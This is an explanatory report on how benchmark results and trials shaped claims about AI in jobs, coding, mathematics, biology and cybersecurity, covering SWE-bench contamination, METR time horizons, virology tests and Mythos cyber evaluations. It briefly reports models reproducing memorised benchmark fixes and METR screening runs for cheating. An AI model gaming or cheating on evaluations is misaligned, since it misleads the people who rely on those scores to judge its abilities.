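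Felten and his colleagues never predicted job losses. They chose the word "exposure" because it leaves open whether AI replaces workers or helps them, and wrote in 2021 that their score did not measure how "substitutable or automatable an occupation is". They gave the example of telemarketers, who might lose their jobs to bots or use AI prompts to sell more. American hospitals hired more radiologists even as software for reading scans improved.

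This defence answers the headlines, but it also means that a training department can't use a high score to decide whether to train more accountants or fewer, since employment could rise or fall either way. Data on how people use AI may be more helpful. Brynjolfsson and colleagues used records from Anthropic's chatbot, Claude, to separate occupations in which people mostly handed tasks over to AI from those in which they worked alongside it. Employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell in the first group, with no similar pattern in the second. However, the records come from one company's product, and the tasks that people hand over could change with the next model.

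## Coding benchmarks and forecasts of automated research

Forecasts of automated AI research depend much more on test scores than economists' job forecasts, which used few or none. If AI systems could do the work of the engineers who build them, progress might become much faster, so forecasters watch programming tests for early signs of this. Two measures have been especially influential: SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 repairs to real software, and the time horizon, which expresses a system's ability as the length of the tasks it can complete.

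### Five hundred software repairs

The original SWE-bench, released in 2023, uses problems that people reported in 12 open-source Python projects and that programmers later fixed. An AI system gets the report and the code as it stood before the fix, and has to write its own fix. That fix has to pass every test in two sets that the system never sees. One set checks whether the problem is gone, and the other checks that the rest of the program still works. Since every problem comes with a fix that a person wrote, the human score is 100% by construction. The benchmark measures how many of these past repairs a system can reproduce, so a high score doesn't show that the system is better than the programmers.

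OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* explained that some tests rejected correct fixes and some problem reports were too vague. In 2024 the company had software engineers review 1,699 problems, with three reviewing each, and kept 500. Developers soon quoted scores on these 500 problems whenever they launched a model. OpenAI also tracked coding abilities under its Preparedness Framework, its rules for handling dangerous capabilities.

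In February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores and advised other developers to do the same. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) noted that the best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. To find out why, at least six engineers examined each of 138 problems that OpenAI's o3 model had not consistently solved in 64 attempts. They found serious flaws in 82 of them (59.4%). In 49 cases the tests required a detail that a correct fix did not need, such as a function named `get_annotation` when that name did not appear in the problem report. In 26 cases the tests checked for extra features, such as fixes for three bugs when the report described only one.

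The 138 problems were the hardest in the set, so the 59.4% does not apply to the whole benchmark. But the 82 problems are 16.4% of all 500. If nobody could solve them without inside knowledge, the highest score possible without it would be 83.6%, and the best system was already within about 14 problems of that.

Some models had information about the tasks beyond what they were given. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one of them, the tests required a parameter called `edit_only`, which the report did not specify, and the model's written reasoning recalled which later version of the software had introduced it. OpenAI then used GPT-5 to question three models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google about every problem. All three could reproduce the original fix or the exact wording of the report for some problems. Google's Gemini 3 Flash did so when given only a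 problem's identification code.

Bad tests lower the scores and contamination raises them, so a model that gains three points may be better at programming or may only have memorized more solutions. These flaws made the benchmark useless for comparing the best models, but they do not show that the models had stopped improving. OpenAI recommended a newer set, SWE-bench Pro, in which it found fewer and milder cases of contamination.

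### How METR measures a time horizon

METR (Model Evaluation & Threat Research) is a non-profit that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities. Its paper *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) proposed measuring a system by how long people take to do the tasks it can complete. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the current procedure.

METR first hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, and asks them to finish each task as quickly as they can. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts. If one person takes an hour and another takes four, the task counts as √(1 × 4) = 2 hours long. Where METR has no reliable times, it uses an expert's estimate or the time someone took while checking the task.

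The AI system then attempts each task six times, and reviewers look for runs in which it cheated. Finally, METR fits a curve that relates the system's success to the logarithm of the human time. It can be written as

probability of success = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)ᵇ)

where *t* is the human time and *b* determines how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the probability is one half, so *h* is the *50% time horizon*. Suppose *h* is two hours and *b* is 1. The system would complete 80% of 30-minute tasks and 20% of eight-hour tasks, and its 80% time horizon would be 30 minutes.

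The 50% horizon was about two seconds for GPT-2, a model from 2019, according to *AI Time Horizons Double Every Seven Months, METR Study Shows* (2026). The figures for later models come from METR and from Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*:

| Model | When METR added it | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | About 2.3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | December 2025 | 4.9 hours |
| GPT-5.2 | February 2026 | 5.9 hours |
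| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12.0 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview, early version | May 2026 | At least 16 hours |

With the last of these, METR added a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. METR explained in its *February 2026 progress report* (2026) that most of the tasks behind the original measurements took people eight hours or less. Longer tasks are expensive to calibrate. Having two people attempt each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take 3,200 hours of specialists' time and could easily cost more than a million dollars, according to *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI*.

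### What a doubling means

The chart of these horizons became famous because it showed them doubling about every seven months since 2019, and more recently about every four. Coast FM's *AI is developing so fast it is becoming hard to measure* (2026) described AI as "getting twice as good" every seven months. Doubling the horizon is a smaller improvement than that suggests. In the example above, an increase from two hours to four would raise success on two-hour tasks from 50% to 67%.

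METR warns against several other readings. A two-hour horizon does not mean that the system works for two hours, because it usually finishes several times faster than a person. Nor does it mean that the system has an even chance on every two-hour task. On tasks lasting between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The human times come from people new to the project, so they are closer to what a freelancer would need than a regular employee. Nearly all the tasks involve software, with instructions clear enough for a computer to mark the result.

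Two re-analyses in late 2026 tested how much the results depend on METR's choices. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, allowed for uncertainty in the human times, which METR treats as exact. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but the horizons rose by 28–47% when the analysis accounted for people's failed attempts. ErnestScribbler could not rule out that METR may have given its harder tasks to stronger people, which would bias the trend.

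Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, used 228 tasks and 26 AI systems to question the shape of the curve. Tasks that took people 30 minutes were hardly more difficult for the systems than tasks that took two minutes. Above 30 minutes, difficulty rose steadily with the logarithm of the time people needed. Going from three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. This makes some of the earlier growth less impressive than it looks on the chart, but not the growth since GPT-5, which took place entirely above 30 minutes.

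### Developers, maintainers and researchers at work

METR also ran a randomised trial to see whether AI helped experienced open-source developers. With the AI tools of early 2025, they took 19% longer to complete their work, according to *METR's Time Horizon Metric Reveals AI's Exponential Task Gains*. In the same year, METR's chart showed AI improving exponentially. The results are compatible because the trial measured people working with AI on software they knew well, while the chart measures AI working alone on self-contained tasks.

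Rosa Del Mar (2026), a site that summarises AI discussions, noted that by 2026 the trial was hard to repeat because developers had become less willing to let chance decide whether they could use AI. The developers who gain most from AI have the most reason to refuse, so a new trial of the remaining volunteers would probably underestimate the benefit. The 19% figure describes tools that are now well over a year and a half old and should not be used as an estimate for current ones.

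Passing automatic tests is also a lower standard than producing code that a project will accept. *AI Time Horizons Double Every Seven Months* reports that maintainers, the people who decide which changes go into a project, rejected half of the AI-written changes that had passed SWE-bench's tests, citing the quality of the code and breaches of the project's conventions. Maintainers also reject changes written by people, so not all of these rejections show a weakness of AI. But METR also found that AI systems performed substantially worse when reviewers judged the whole piece of work instead of relying on automatic scoring.

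The most direct evidence on AI research comes from OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), which covers the company's own staff. In October 2026, its AI agents finished an estimated 46% of the delegated tasks that would take a person two to four hours without anyone stepping in, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, success rose from 13% to 35%. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reported that results also varied with the type of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing code that runs finished models.

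The doubling from 23% to 46% does not measure improvement in the models alone. OpenAI cautioned that researchers may have changed which tasks they give to agents. Researchers who learn which tasks an agent can do will get a higher success rate from the same agent, but they could also lower the rate by giving better agents harder tasks.

The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) adds that the researchers criticised the agents' judgement and complained about "AI slop". Yet in a survey of 101 staff, the median respondent would hypothetically have given up 40% of their team's headcount for three months of access to the best agents. They credited people with the ideas behind GPT-6 Astra, but said OpenAI's coding agent had helped produce key insights for its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra.

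### A gap of 33 times

At OpenAI, success fell slightly below 50% on tasks as short as two to four hours, five months after METR had measured a horizon of at least 16 hours for an Anthropic model. Naam (2026) argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that such gaps discredit forecasts based on METR's chart. He compared 80% horizons, using estimates that convert a model's score on a broader index of benchmarks into METR's hours. For the same models, these estimates were 33 times as long as the horizon on OpenAI's internal work and 41 times as long as the horizon on Google's. In another comparison, he estimated the best models' horizon at 26.7 hours on September 1, 133 times OpenAI's figure, which implies a horizon of about 12 minutes on OpenAI's internal work.

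Part of the gap comes from whose time is used to measure a task's length. OpenAI's researchers know their own code, so a job that takes them two hours might take METR's contractors eight, and METR would count it as an eight-hour task.

Impossible tasks could explain more of the gap. Some of the tasks that researchers give a system may have no solution, whereas METR repairs or removes broken tasks. If one task in ten were impossible, a system would have to complete 89% of the others to reach 80% overall, which would halve its 80% horizon on the curve in the earlier example. If more than one in five were impossible, no system could reach 80%. This makes an 80% horizon measured on ordinary work very sensitive to the share of impossible tasks, so Naam's ratios of 33 and 41 are a poor estimate of how far the benchmark exaggerates. The 50% figures are more robust, and they also show a considerable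 gap.

METR has since made its tests more like research by adding much longer and more open-ended tasks for *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), published on November 20. Some abilities were still growing exponentially, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), but models were weaker when a task needed judgement. When METR asked them to design new tests of AI, its staff considered none of the designs useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

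Training methods probably explain the difference. Developers improve models by rewarding correct answers, which is easiest when a computer can check them. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found faster progress on three measures, concentrated in programming and mathematics, and warned that the acceleration might not extend to work that is harder to check.

### FrontierMath

In mathematics, a cautious finding can quickly go out of date. FrontierMath is a set of 300 problems from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. The problems range from undergraduate level to questions that challenge Fields Medal winners. *How well do humans perform on FrontierMath?* (Epoch AI, 2025) describes a competition at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that supplied a human baseline. About forty strong undergraduates and specialists, in eight teams, had four and a half hours and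 internet access to solve 23 problems.

The average team solved 19% of the problems. OpenAI's o4-mini solved 22%, or five problems, which is less than one problem more than the average team. Together the eight teams solved 35%, counting every problem that at least one team got right. Neither human figure is quite fair. The average is too low for a well-staffed team, because no team had specialists in all four advanced subjects. The combined score gives people eight chances at each problem and o4-mini only one.

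Epoch AI also estimated how people would score on the full benchmark, which has a smaller share of the hardest problems. Adjusting for the difference in difficulty gave 30% for the average team and 52% for all the teams together. But the same adjustment predicted a score of about 37% for o4-mini, which had scored 19%. Epoch AI concluded that AI was not yet unambiguously superhuman on FrontierMath but probably soon would be, and expected it to pass a human score of 30–50% by the end of the year.

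The conclusion was reasonable but soon out of date. In July 2025 Epoch AI launched Tier 4, a harder set of problems, on which the best system scored about 5%. In September 2026 GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a revised version and solved the one remaining problem that no AI had solved, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (September 2026). Epoch AI declared the tier saturated. A government whose 2025 plans assumed that AI was roughly level with a team of good students would have been badly wrong within 15 months.

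By then, AI systems were also producing new mathematics. On October 6, 2026, OpenAI released results from an internal model, with computer-checkable versions of many proofs. The next day, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error and revised fourteen others, The Rundown AI reported. The work left for people was increasingly checking results, a skill that FrontierMath scores had not measured.

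### Is AI speeding up AI research?

Forecasters care about coding and mathematics mainly because these skills could advance AI research. In August 2026 Anthropic estimated that its model Claude led 26% of the company's research and development work, up from under 1% in February. Claude counted as leading when it completed most of a task from a broad instruction under human supervision. The estimate relied partly on Claude's own ratings.

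METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic's models had been improving at 1.9 times their earlier rate on an index of benchmarks, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. METR thought AI assistance probably accounted for most of the acceleration. However, it had no control group, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot check this judgement.

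Anthropic's safety policy sets a *capability threshold*, a level of ability that requires a specified response, at progress twice as fast as before AI contributed much to research. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, concluded that Anthropic appeared to have crossed this threshold. Anthropic had told investors only that it "may imminently meet" it. The public figures are consistent with either statement, because the estimate's interval runs from 1.5 to 2.8.

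Cotra, who works at METR but did not contribute to the assessment, also estimated how much faster the researchers must be working. Models improve through larger training runs and better methods. If each normally contributes half of the progress and training runs keep growing at their old pace, methods must improve three times as fast for total progress to double, since (1 + 3)/2 = 2. Improving methods takes labour and computing power for experiments. If these matter equally, the rate of discovery rises with the square root of labour, so tripling that rate takes nine times as much labour.

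Her range for this step was four to nine times. She raised it to about ten because the easiest discoveries come first, and noted that Anthropic's staff informally estimated 12. The result depends heavily on the square root. If labour accounted for three quarters of the effect instead of half, the same tripling would take only about four times as much labour.

### Forecasts and the House of Lords

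METR's figures became the basis for forecasts of when AI will surpass people generally. The AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI automates its own development. According to Transformer's *Against the METR graph*, the group called METR's time horizon "the best benchmark currently available for extrapolating to very capable AIs". In the scenario, the group assumed the horizon's growth would keep speeding up. Naam calculated that the scenario's 80% horizons were more than 110 times those on real work at OpenAI and Google.

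The AI Futures Project nevertheless moved its dates earlier in its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (November 2026), whose authors all thought that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027, barring a substantial deliberate slowdown. Their main evidence was now an estimate that AI was already speeding up one laboratory's research, rather than the task-length chart. Mowshowitz (2026) wrote in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR's estimate for Anthropic was several months ahead of the original scenario. Naam's objection to extrapolating from METR's chart is therefore not enough to refute the new forecast, but its weakness is that it depends on evidence few people can see.

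Forecasts based on the chart have also been too cautious. In early 2026 the longest measured horizon was about five hours, and the past trend implied somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of the year. Cotra predicted 24 hours, but within about a month she thought this was much too low (*I underestimated AI capabilities again*, 2026).

In the House of Lords on February 3, 2026, Baroness Berger asked the British government when it expected AI to surpass human capabilities. Lord Leong, answering for the government, said that "some experts" believed this could happen by 2030. Berger took his answer to mean that superintelligent AI was expected within "the next couple of years". In less than a minute of debate, a possibility raised by some experts had become an expectation with an earlier date. The transcript (Parallel Parliament, 2026) contains no benchmark result.

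Lord Ranger of Northwood then said that most experts predicted 2040 to 2045, "if at all". He named no source either, though his dates are close to 2047, the forecast for all tasks in the 2023 survey of AI researchers. Lord Tarassenko cited the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, published that day, for its finding that AI was improving faster than anticipated. He gave no figure, and asked for a group of experts to investigate.

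Leong did not say whether the government would set one up. He pointed to the AI Security Institute, the government body that tests advanced models, which had carried out more than 30 tests in the previous couple of months. He gave no results. When Berger asked about regulation, he said that the government would legislate "where necessary". He did not correct Berger's date or Ranger's.

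## Biology tests and the decision to add safeguards

In biology, test results have contributed to restrictions on what AI models will tell people. In April 2025, researchers reported that OpenAI's o3 had outscored most expert virologists on a written test about laboratory problems. Within three months, Anthropic and OpenAI had both released models with stronger safeguards against biological misuse. Both companies acted because they could not rule out that their models could help an amateur make a weapon. Neither had shown that its model could do so, which is a stronger claim and harder to support with a written test.

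### A test written by virologists

SecureBio, a non-profit that works to prevent pandemics, developed the Virology Capabilities Test with the Center for AI Safety, MIT's Media Lab and the Brazilian university UFABC. Chow explains in the TIME article *AI Outsmarts Virus Experts in the Lab, Raising Biohazard Fears* that virologists helped create practical questions that a web search would not answer. A typical question describes an experiment that has gone wrong and asks for the most likely cause. According to eWeek, the test had 322 questions, many with images.

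The human baseline came from people who had a doctorate in virology or were working on one. The headline comparison used questions from the areas they said they knew best. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) reports that these experts had 15 to 30 minutes per question and could use any resource except AI and colleagues. This is a far better baseline than the one for SQuAD, which used online workers who had about 24 seconds. The ban on colleagues still matters, because a virologist with a failed experiment would often ask a colleague about it.

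The experts averaged 22.1%, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 37.6% and o3 scored 43.8%. o3 also did better than 94% of the experts on questions from their own specialities. The gap between the averages is too large to be sampling error. Even if the experts had given only 100 answers in total, a lead of about ten points would have been statistically significant by the usual formula, and o3 led by 21.7 points.

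The scoring rule makes the gap look wider than it is, though. Each question lists between four and ten statements, and an answer counts only if it selects all the true ones and no others. Suppose every question had five statements and each judgement was independent. Someone who judged 74% of statements correctly would get 0.74⁵ ≈ 22% of the questions right, and someone who judged 85% correctly would get 0.85⁵ ≈ 44%. o3's score was double the experts', but on these rough assumptions it led by only 11 percentage points on single statements.

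TIME's headline placed the contest "in the Lab", but neither the experts nor the models did any laboratory work for the test.

### Acting without proof

Both companies already had capability thresholds for biology. A model meets OpenAI's threshold for "High" capability if it could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. The *Preparedness Framework* defines severe harm as thousands of people killed or badly injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic losses.

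Anthropic was the first company to act. In May 2025, it released Claude Opus 4 under a stricter set of protections called AI Safety Level 3. Separate software monitors conversations and blocks a narrow class of answers about weapons, and more than 100 security measures protect the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft. Anthropic wrote that it had "not yet determined" whether Opus 4 needed these protections, but its policy requires them unless the company has established that a model is sufficiently far below the threshold. Anthropic had established this for the previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, but had still begun preparing the protections for later models, as its *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains.

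In June, OpenAI said it expected its coming models to reach the High level in biology. In July it treated ChatGPT agent, a version of its chatbot that carries out tasks on a computer, as having reached that level. OpenAI called the decision precautionary and acknowledged that it did not have "definitive evidence" that the model had reached it. An employee quoted by Fortune (2025) said it would have been "deeply irresponsible" to release the model without safeguards like those OpenAI had added. Google DeepMind also added protections that year, after its Gemini 2.5 Deep Think set off an early-warning alert for chemical and biological risk, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*.

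A company that no longer has good evidence that a model is safe can say that it cannot rule out danger. Showing that the model is dangerous would require evidence that people using it succeed at something harmful they could not otherwise do. Benchmark scores below those of experts used to provide evidence of safety, because a model that cannot answer virologists' questions is unlikely to be much use to an amateur. Luca Righetti, writing for METR (2026), points out that models now beat experts on most biology benchmarks, so those benchmarks can no longer rule out risk. However, a high score does not show that an amateur could act on the model's answers.

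The companies used a superhuman claim sensibly here, because they drew only the conclusion that the score could support. The safeguards sometimes block legitimate scientific questions, as Anthropic admits, but the harm they are meant to prevent is much greater.

Anthropic included the virology test's results in the reports it publishes with new models, but Zhang and colleagues say the company's own trials with novices also contributed to the decision on Opus 4. Those trials found that AI helped people plan how to acquire a biological weapon, although such studies had typically involved only eight to ten participants. Elon Musk's company xAI responded most directly to the virology test. In its draft risk framework of February 2025, xAI acknowledged the virology study, whose results it had received before publication, and said it would "potentially utilize" certain safeguards for virology questions.

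### Reports and testimony

The 94% figure reached governments through the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. Its summary of biological risks stated that a model had outperformed 94% of experts "at troubleshooting virology lab protocols". The report later used the result as an example of AI providing *tacit knowledge*, the practical know-how that people usually acquire only by working in a laboratory. This goes a little beyond the evidence, because o3 had answered questions about such know-how and nobody had tried to use its answers. But the summary described the effect on real risk as substantially uncertain, and reported that several companies had added safeguards because they could not rule out such an effect. An earlier update for governments, in *International AI Safety Report 2025* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025), had also described the safeguards as precautionary.

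In December 2025 Jassi Pannu, a doctor at the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, told a US House subcommittee that some language models "now outperform expert virologists" on the test. Her written testimony, Pannu (2025), in *Examining Biosecurity at the Intersection of AI and Biology*, mentioned the test in one sentence of a survey of about eight benchmarks, including one on which she said AI still trailed experts. Of her five main recommendations, the only one about language models was that Congress fund the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the government's AI testing body, to track the models' benefits and risks. The others concerned specialised biological models, biological data, laboratory safety and synthetic DNA. She also noted that federal law did not require companies to report their safety tests.

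In June 2026 the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI signed an open letter calling for uniform rules on screening orders for synthetic DNA. They wrote of "a real possibility" that AI would erode the knowledge barriers that have kept biological weapons out of the wrong hands. In its story about the letter, The Decoder said that AI outperformed virologists "on questions about lab procedures", which is what the test measured.

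### 153 novices in a laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI helps beginners with real laboratory work. In the summer of 2025, the researchers recruited 153 people around Boston, mostly undergraduates, with little or no experience of the techniques. They randomly assigned 76 to use the internet without AI. The other 77 could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety filters switched off.

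Over eight weeks, participants in both groups worked alone on five tasks that used harmless materials but required skills relevant to making viruses. They had 39 four-hour sessions, and staff gave them safety training but no technical help. The researchers who assessed the results did not know who had used AI.

The main measure was how many people completed all three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The ratio of the two rates was 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The data are therefore consistent with effects ranging from AI cutting the success rate by about three quarters to AI multiplying it by about 2.6.

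Before the results were known, biology experts and experienced forecasters predicted that 12% of participants would succeed without AI and 27% with it, a ratio of 2.25. That ratio is inside the interval, so the trial does not exclude a doubling. But four of the 77 people in the AI group succeeded, which gives a 95% interval for their success rate that reaches only about 13% and so excludes the predicted 27%. The trial is good evidence that few novices could complete the work with the models of mid-2025, but weak evidence about how much those models improved their small chances. A trial of this size would detect a doubling of the odds of success only about 36% of the time.

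Other results suggest that AI helped somewhat. In one core task, growing cells, 68.8% succeeded with AI and 55.3% without it, but the difference fell just short of statistical significance. Among people who attended nearly every session, the difference was larger and significant. At 21 of the 22 stages that the researchers tracked across four tasks, the share of people who got that far was higher in the AI group. Hong and colleagues also combined the tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI multiplied success on a typical task by 1.42, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the main result.

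### Other trials

A smaller laboratory trial pointed the same way. In *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025) asked ten Los Alamos National Laboratory employees who had never worked in a biology laboratory to carry out a common three-day procedure. On the first attempt, three of the five people with AI completed it, compared with one of the five who had only the internet. If AI made no difference, a gap at least this large in AI's favour would still occur about one time in four. Experts also helped people who got stuck, so the trial did not test what novices can do without expert help.

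The effects on written work were much clearer. Zhang and colleagues gave novices up to 13 hours to solve difficult biology problems on paper or computer, and those with AI were about four times as accurate as those without. On four of the tests, the researchers could compare novices with experts who had not used AI, and the novices with AI did better on three. But only ten people did the written and multiple-choice tasks, and some participants already had experience testing language models or writing prompts.

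The UK AI Security Institute's December 2025 *Frontier AI Trends Report* found a similar effect when people without a scientific background wrote plans for a virology experiment. AI multiplied their odds of producing a feasible plan by 4.7, but their success rate rose by a smaller factor. If 20% had succeeded without AI, for example, the odds would have risen from 0.25 to about 1.18, or a success rate of 54%.

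| Trial | Participants | Work | AI compared with internet only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hong and colleagues | 153 novices | Laboratory, three core tasks | 0.79 times the success rate (0.24–2.62) |
| Romero-Severson and colleagues | 10 novices | Laboratory, one procedure | 3 of 5 against 1 of 5 on the first attempt |
| Zhang and colleagues | 57 novices | Written and computer tasks | 4.16 times the accuracy (2.63–6.87) |
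| UK AI Security Institute | Non-experts | Written plans | 4.7 times the odds of a feasible plan (2.8–7.9) |

The Institute also reported that in its own unpublished studies, novices with AI could succeed at hard laboratory tasks, and that those who used it more were more likely to succeed. More determined novices may simply have used AI more and also succeeded more often. In the Boston trial, Hong and colleagues tested the link between AI use and success for only one task, growing cells, and found that heavier use did not predict success.

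### Do written tests overstate practical help?

These results may mean that written tests exaggerate how much AI helps in practice. Hong and colleagues chose models partly for their high scores on the virology test, yet the models often recommended the wrong materials for one of the core tasks, a mistake an expert might have caught. The test questions also came from virologists, who know which details of a failed experiment matter, while a beginner has to notice those details before asking about them. Both groups in the trial rated YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model. Between the second and eighth weeks, the AI users became less convinced that AI was helping them, while the people without it became more convinced that it would have helped.

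The opposing reading is that the trial is weak evidence about current models or trained users. Its participants mostly used models that are now well over a year old, and AI has improved greatly since. They had four hours of training in using AI, and 40% of those with access never showed it a photograph of their work. Zhang and colleagues found that models working alone often scored higher than novices who were using them, which suggests that the novices were not making full use of the models. Hong and colleagues themselves advise against treating their results as a worst-case estimate.

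The two readings are compatible. In mid-2025, a model that outscored virologists on a written test did not make most beginners competent in a laboratory, and Righetti says the result led several people to lower their estimates of the risk somewhat. But the 5.2% success rate is not an estimate of what a trained biologist could do with a model released in late 2026. It may also overstate what a novice could have done alone in 2025, because the researchers supplied a fully equipped laboratory and simplified some of the work.

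### The position in late 2026

Developers still use the virology test. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) gives a new model's results on the test's text-only questions, on which experts had scored 21.1%. It describes the test as measuring knowledge relevant to risk, not the ability to misuse biology from start to finish.

Anthropic now has a lower threshold for help with known kinds of chemical and biological weapons and a higher one for help with new kinds. By September 2026 it was treating Claude Opus 5.5 as having reached the lower threshold, according to *System Card: Claude Opus 5.5*. In November it judged that a more capable model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had not crossed the higher one. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz agreed in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (November 2026), but doubted that such tests would catch a sudden jump in capability in advance.

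His doubt is reasonable, partly because trials are slow. Righetti's team of four spent more than a year on the Boston trial, and AI companies released four new frontier models while it was running. Companies usually have days or weeks between finishing a model and releasing it. A trial for the higher threshold would be harder, because researchers would have to recruit teams of experts instead of novices and decide what counts as success at designing something that does not yet exist.

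## Cyber capability claims and the 2026 restrictions on models

In biology, AI companies decided for themselves when to add safeguards, but in cybersecurity the US government intervened. On June 12, 2026, it placed export controls on Anthropic's two most capable models, and Anthropic shut both down for every customer that night. Nine weeks earlier, the company had announced that AI could find and exploit software flaws better than almost any human expert.

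### Old flaws in well-tested software

Anthropic introduced a model called Claude Mythos Preview in *Project Glasswing* (2026), published on April 7. The company wrote that AI models could now "surpass all but the most skilled humans at finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities". A *vulnerability* is a flaw that an attacker could use, and an *exploit* is code that uses it. Anthropic did not release the model publicly but gave access to 11 partners, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, and to more than 40 other organisations, so that they could repair their software before attackers had anything similar.

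This claim of superhuman performance had no human baseline, since Anthropic reported no test in which people and the model attempted the same tasks. The main evidence was flaws the model had found in real programs. One had remained for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Another had remained for 16 years in the video software FFmpeg, in a line of code that automated testing tools had run five million times. Scores on CyberGym, a benchmark of known flaws, were secondary evidence. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) confirms that Anthropic based its April results on a search for new flaws.

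New flaws are good evidence of a model's capability because nobody had published them, so the model could not have memorised them. Developers can also check a flaw by reproducing it, so the result depends less on human opinion, as in chess. But nobody knows how many flaws the model missed, so researchers can estimate its precision and not its recall. And although people had missed one flaw for 27 years, they might have found it with an equally expensive search.

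Anthropic's *Project Glasswing: An initial update* (May 22, 2026) gave the first figures on precision. The model had scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects and reported 6,202 flaws it rated high or critical in severity. Six outside security firms, and in a few cases Anthropic itself, checked 1,752 of these. They confirmed 1,587 (90.6%) as real but only 1,094 (62.4%) as high or critical, so the model usually found real flaws but often overrated their severity. If the rest are similar, the full list contains nearly 3,900 high or critical flaws.

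### Tests by the UK government

The UK's AI Security Institute tested Mythos Preview independently. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that the model solved 73% of expert-level exercises. No model could complete any of these exercises before April 2025. The Institute also ran a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, from first reconnaissance to full control. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, succeeding in three of ten attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model.

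With only ten attempts, the 95% interval for the model's success rate runs from about 7% to 65%. The Institute's figure of 20 hours for a person to complete the attack is an estimate, not a measured baseline. The simulated network was also an easy target, because no staff defended it and the model was not penalized for setting off alarms. The Institute therefore concluded that the model could attack small, poorly defended networks once it had access to them, and that its chances against well-defended ones were unknown.

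In May the Institute tested a newer version, which completed the first simulation in six of ten attempts and a second, previously unsolved one in three of ten (Shah, 2026, *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*). According to The Decoder's *Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations*, the Institute had estimated in November 2025 that cyber capabilities were doubling every eight months. In February it shortened this to 4.7 months, and Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then exceeded the faster trend.

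### Was the claim inflated?

Some sceptics pointed out that GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on a range of benchmarks, and that its release had caused no catastrophe. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 11, 2026) found two reasons for the apparent tie. Some testers had used an early version of Mythos Preview, and several of the benchmarks were close to saturation. Epoch AI combined about fifteen benchmarks, most of which measure the ability to write exploits, into a single index. On this index, the version of Mythos Preview that partners received was about seven months ahead of the trend (90% interval 3 to 13 months), and GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead (1 to 5 months). The intervals overlap, so the size of the gap between the two models is uncertain.

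The evidence on finding flaws was weaker. At 21 organisations, the number of newly recorded serious flaws was 142% above its 2025 level in April and 262% above in May. However, Anthropic had offered up to $100 million in free use of the model, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws if someone had spent as much on running them. The startup AISLE claimed some small, freely available models could recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had showcased. This is a real objection, but recognising a flaw someone else has already found may be much easier than finding it in a large program.

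The maintainers of curl, a widely used data-transfer program, had the most disappointing result. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw in it and raised four false alarms. The lead maintainer saw "no evidence" that it found problems at a more advanced level than earlier tools. But several AI scanners had already examined curl, and a program with few flaws left, like a saturated benchmark, cannot show much difference between a good scanner and an excellent one.

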